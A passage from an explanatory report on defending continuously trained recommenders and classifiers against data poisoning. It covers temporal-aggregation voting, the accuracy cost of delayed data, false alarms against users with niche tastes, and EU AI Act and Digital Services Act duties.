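If the operator collects data until December, and an attacker adds false items from September to October, the attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two. The number of false items doesn't matter. The attacker can also remove honest items, for example by blocking an upload, but can't falsify dates. This restriction on dates is realistic if the platform records them itself.

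The temporal aggregation defence trains a separate model on each period's data and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose 24 monthly models classify a headline. If an attack began no more than eight months ago, it can have affected only the latest eight models, however many items it added. If 14 of the other 16 vote for "politics" and two for "world news", politics wins by at least 14 to 10, even if the attacker controls all eight recent votes. If the older models instead split 11 to 5, the attacker could win by 13 to 11, so the defence cannot guarantee the result for that headline.

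The guarantee for duration is weaker. An eight-month attack could have happened at any time in the two years, including the months whose models voted correctly. Training each model on more than one month of data weakens the guarantee further. If every model uses three months, a one-month attack can affect three models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between 2012 and 2017. Each month, the system sorted new headlines into 41 categories using only data from earlier months. An ordinary model was 54.09 per cent accurate, and temporal aggregation with 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. For a sizeable share of headlines, temporal aggregation guaranteed the correct answer against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

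These figures come from counting votes on clean data, not from running attacks, but the proof covers every attack that fits the time limits. Training also takes little compute, because the operator adds one model a month and keeps the old ones. The method could also make repairs easier, since engineers who discover a two-month attack could drop the two models trained on the affected data.

The method's main weakness is against patient attackers. Michael Smith's fake plays continued for about seven years, and a seller who buys a few false reviews every month would eventually influence all 24 models. The method works better against a spammer who needs a quick result. Wang and Feizi suggest combining it with fast removal of poisoned data, so that an attacker has to work for months to gain an advantage that lasts only days.

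### What delay costs

The guarantee's unavoidable drawback is that it applies to honest data as well as false data. If eight months of false data cannot change the answer for a headline, neither can eight months of honest data.

The cost varies greatly by subject. Wang and Feizi also trained single models on different amounts of recent data, with these results:

| Category | Latest month only | Latest 6 months | Latest 12 months |
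|---|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.1% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| World news | 59.0% | 36.8% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% |

Adding older data lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point overall but by more than 33 points on world news. Part of that drop may come from HuffPost's labels, since many categories appeared only in some months. Performance improved on travel and college headlines. An operator could therefore train on older data for subjects that change slowly and only on recent data for those that change quickly, but would get less protection on the fast-changing subjects.

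All of these models had access to the latest month of data. A defence that holds back new data altogether, to give detectors more time, would probably reduce performance more. Suppose the audience halves every 12 hours for a news story, every 10 days for a popular video and every year for an old film. The table gives the share of the audience that has come and gone before the model can learn anything about the item.

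| Delay | News story | Popular video | Old film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6% | 0.3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1 day | 75% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 1 week | Nearly 100% | 38% | 1% |

A one-day delay would make user feedback almost useless for recommending breaking news, though a recommender could still rank a new story by its subject. The same delay would hardly matter for old films. The periods in the table are invented, and the effect on accuracy can be much smaller than the table suggests. In ByteDance's simulation on advertising clicks, less frequent updates reduced the model's accuracy only slightly.

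Voting among old models is even harder to apply to new items. A video that appeared this month is missing from the training data of 23 of the 24 monthly models. The operator would have to make an exception for new items, but these are among the easiest to promote with fake ratings.

### Who pays for the false alarms

Detectors can also suppress data from people with unusual tastes. The first stage of SemanticShield flags users who mostly choose unpopular items. Another method in the survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues treats users as suspicious if they click on ordinary items but also frequently on very popular ones. Both patterns occur in some attacks but also among many honest users.

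SemanticShield's second stage clears most of the real users, but some groups could have a much higher false-alarm rate than the overall 0.51 per cent. If fans of obscure films made up 1 per cent of users and all the false alarms fell on them, the detector would wrongly flag about half of them, compared with 1 in 200 if the false alarms were spread evenly. A family that shares one account might also be at risk, because a language model would classify its purchases as inconsistent.

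Tests of overall accuracy would hardly register the loss. Li and colleagues measured how often an item that a user actually chose appeared in the user's top 50 recommendations:

| Data | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with SemanticShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 34.65% | 34.34% | 34.50% |
| News | 11.54% | 11.51% | 11.50% |
| Clothing | 2.57% | 2.47% | 2.55% |

The defence recovered about half of the lost accuracy on films and most of it on clothing. On news, accuracy was slightly lower with the defence, though the difference could be due to chance. All of these changes are small, so neither an attack on one product nor the removal of a small group's data would be noticeable. To find out which users a defence harms, an operator would have to measure false alarms and recommendation quality separately for new users, speakers of minority languages and people with niche tastes.

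An operator can reduce the harm by using a suspicious account's history for that account's own recommendations while leaving it out of the shared model. The person still gets relevant suggestions, but other people with the same tastes lose the benefit of that person's data, and the items they like become harder for everyone else to discover.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning (European Commission, *Article 15*). Whether or not there is an attacker, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such feedback loop with suitable measures. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to the Act, gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group of applicants and amplifies that bias by retraining on its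 own decisions.

A separate paragraph covers attackers, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the measures must suit the risks and, where appropriate, address data poisoning. As with Siva Kumar and colleagues' definition of integrity, it is unclear whether "unauthorised" covers customers who post false reviews. But since the paragraph names data poisoning, excluding the most common way of doing it would make little sense.

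High-risk uses under the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. The credit model that learns from false feedback about earlier loans would therefore be high-risk, and so would a system that targets job advertisements. Ordinary spam filters and ordinary recommenders for videos, music or shopping are not high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports in its latest update that the standards bodies had published only one standard by October 2026, on quality management. Developers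 therefore still have no official standard for adequate protection against poisoning.

Large platforms have had separate duties under the Digital Services Act since 2023. Each year, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks from its recommender and from deliberate manipulation by fake or automated accounts. It must take reasonable measures against those risks, pay for an independent audit, and offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The Commission is investigating TikTok under these rules. Smaller platforms must still explain the main factors behind their recommendations, unless they are run by small companies.

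| Duty | Who has it | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Control feedback loops and resist poisoning (AI Act) | Developers of systems for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| The same | Developers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | No, from 2 August 2028 |
| Assess and reduce manipulation risks (Digital Services Act) | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Yes |
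| Explain the main factors in recommendations (Digital Services Act) | Online platforms, except small companies | Yes |

The Digital Services Act leaves the choice of defence to the platform. It doesn't require a cap on each account's data, a golden dataset or a way to roll back a model, and it sets no acceptable rate of false alarms. Large platforms must publish their risk assessments and audit reports, but they may remove confidential information and details that would weaken their security. The published versions may therefore leave out how a platform filters its training data.
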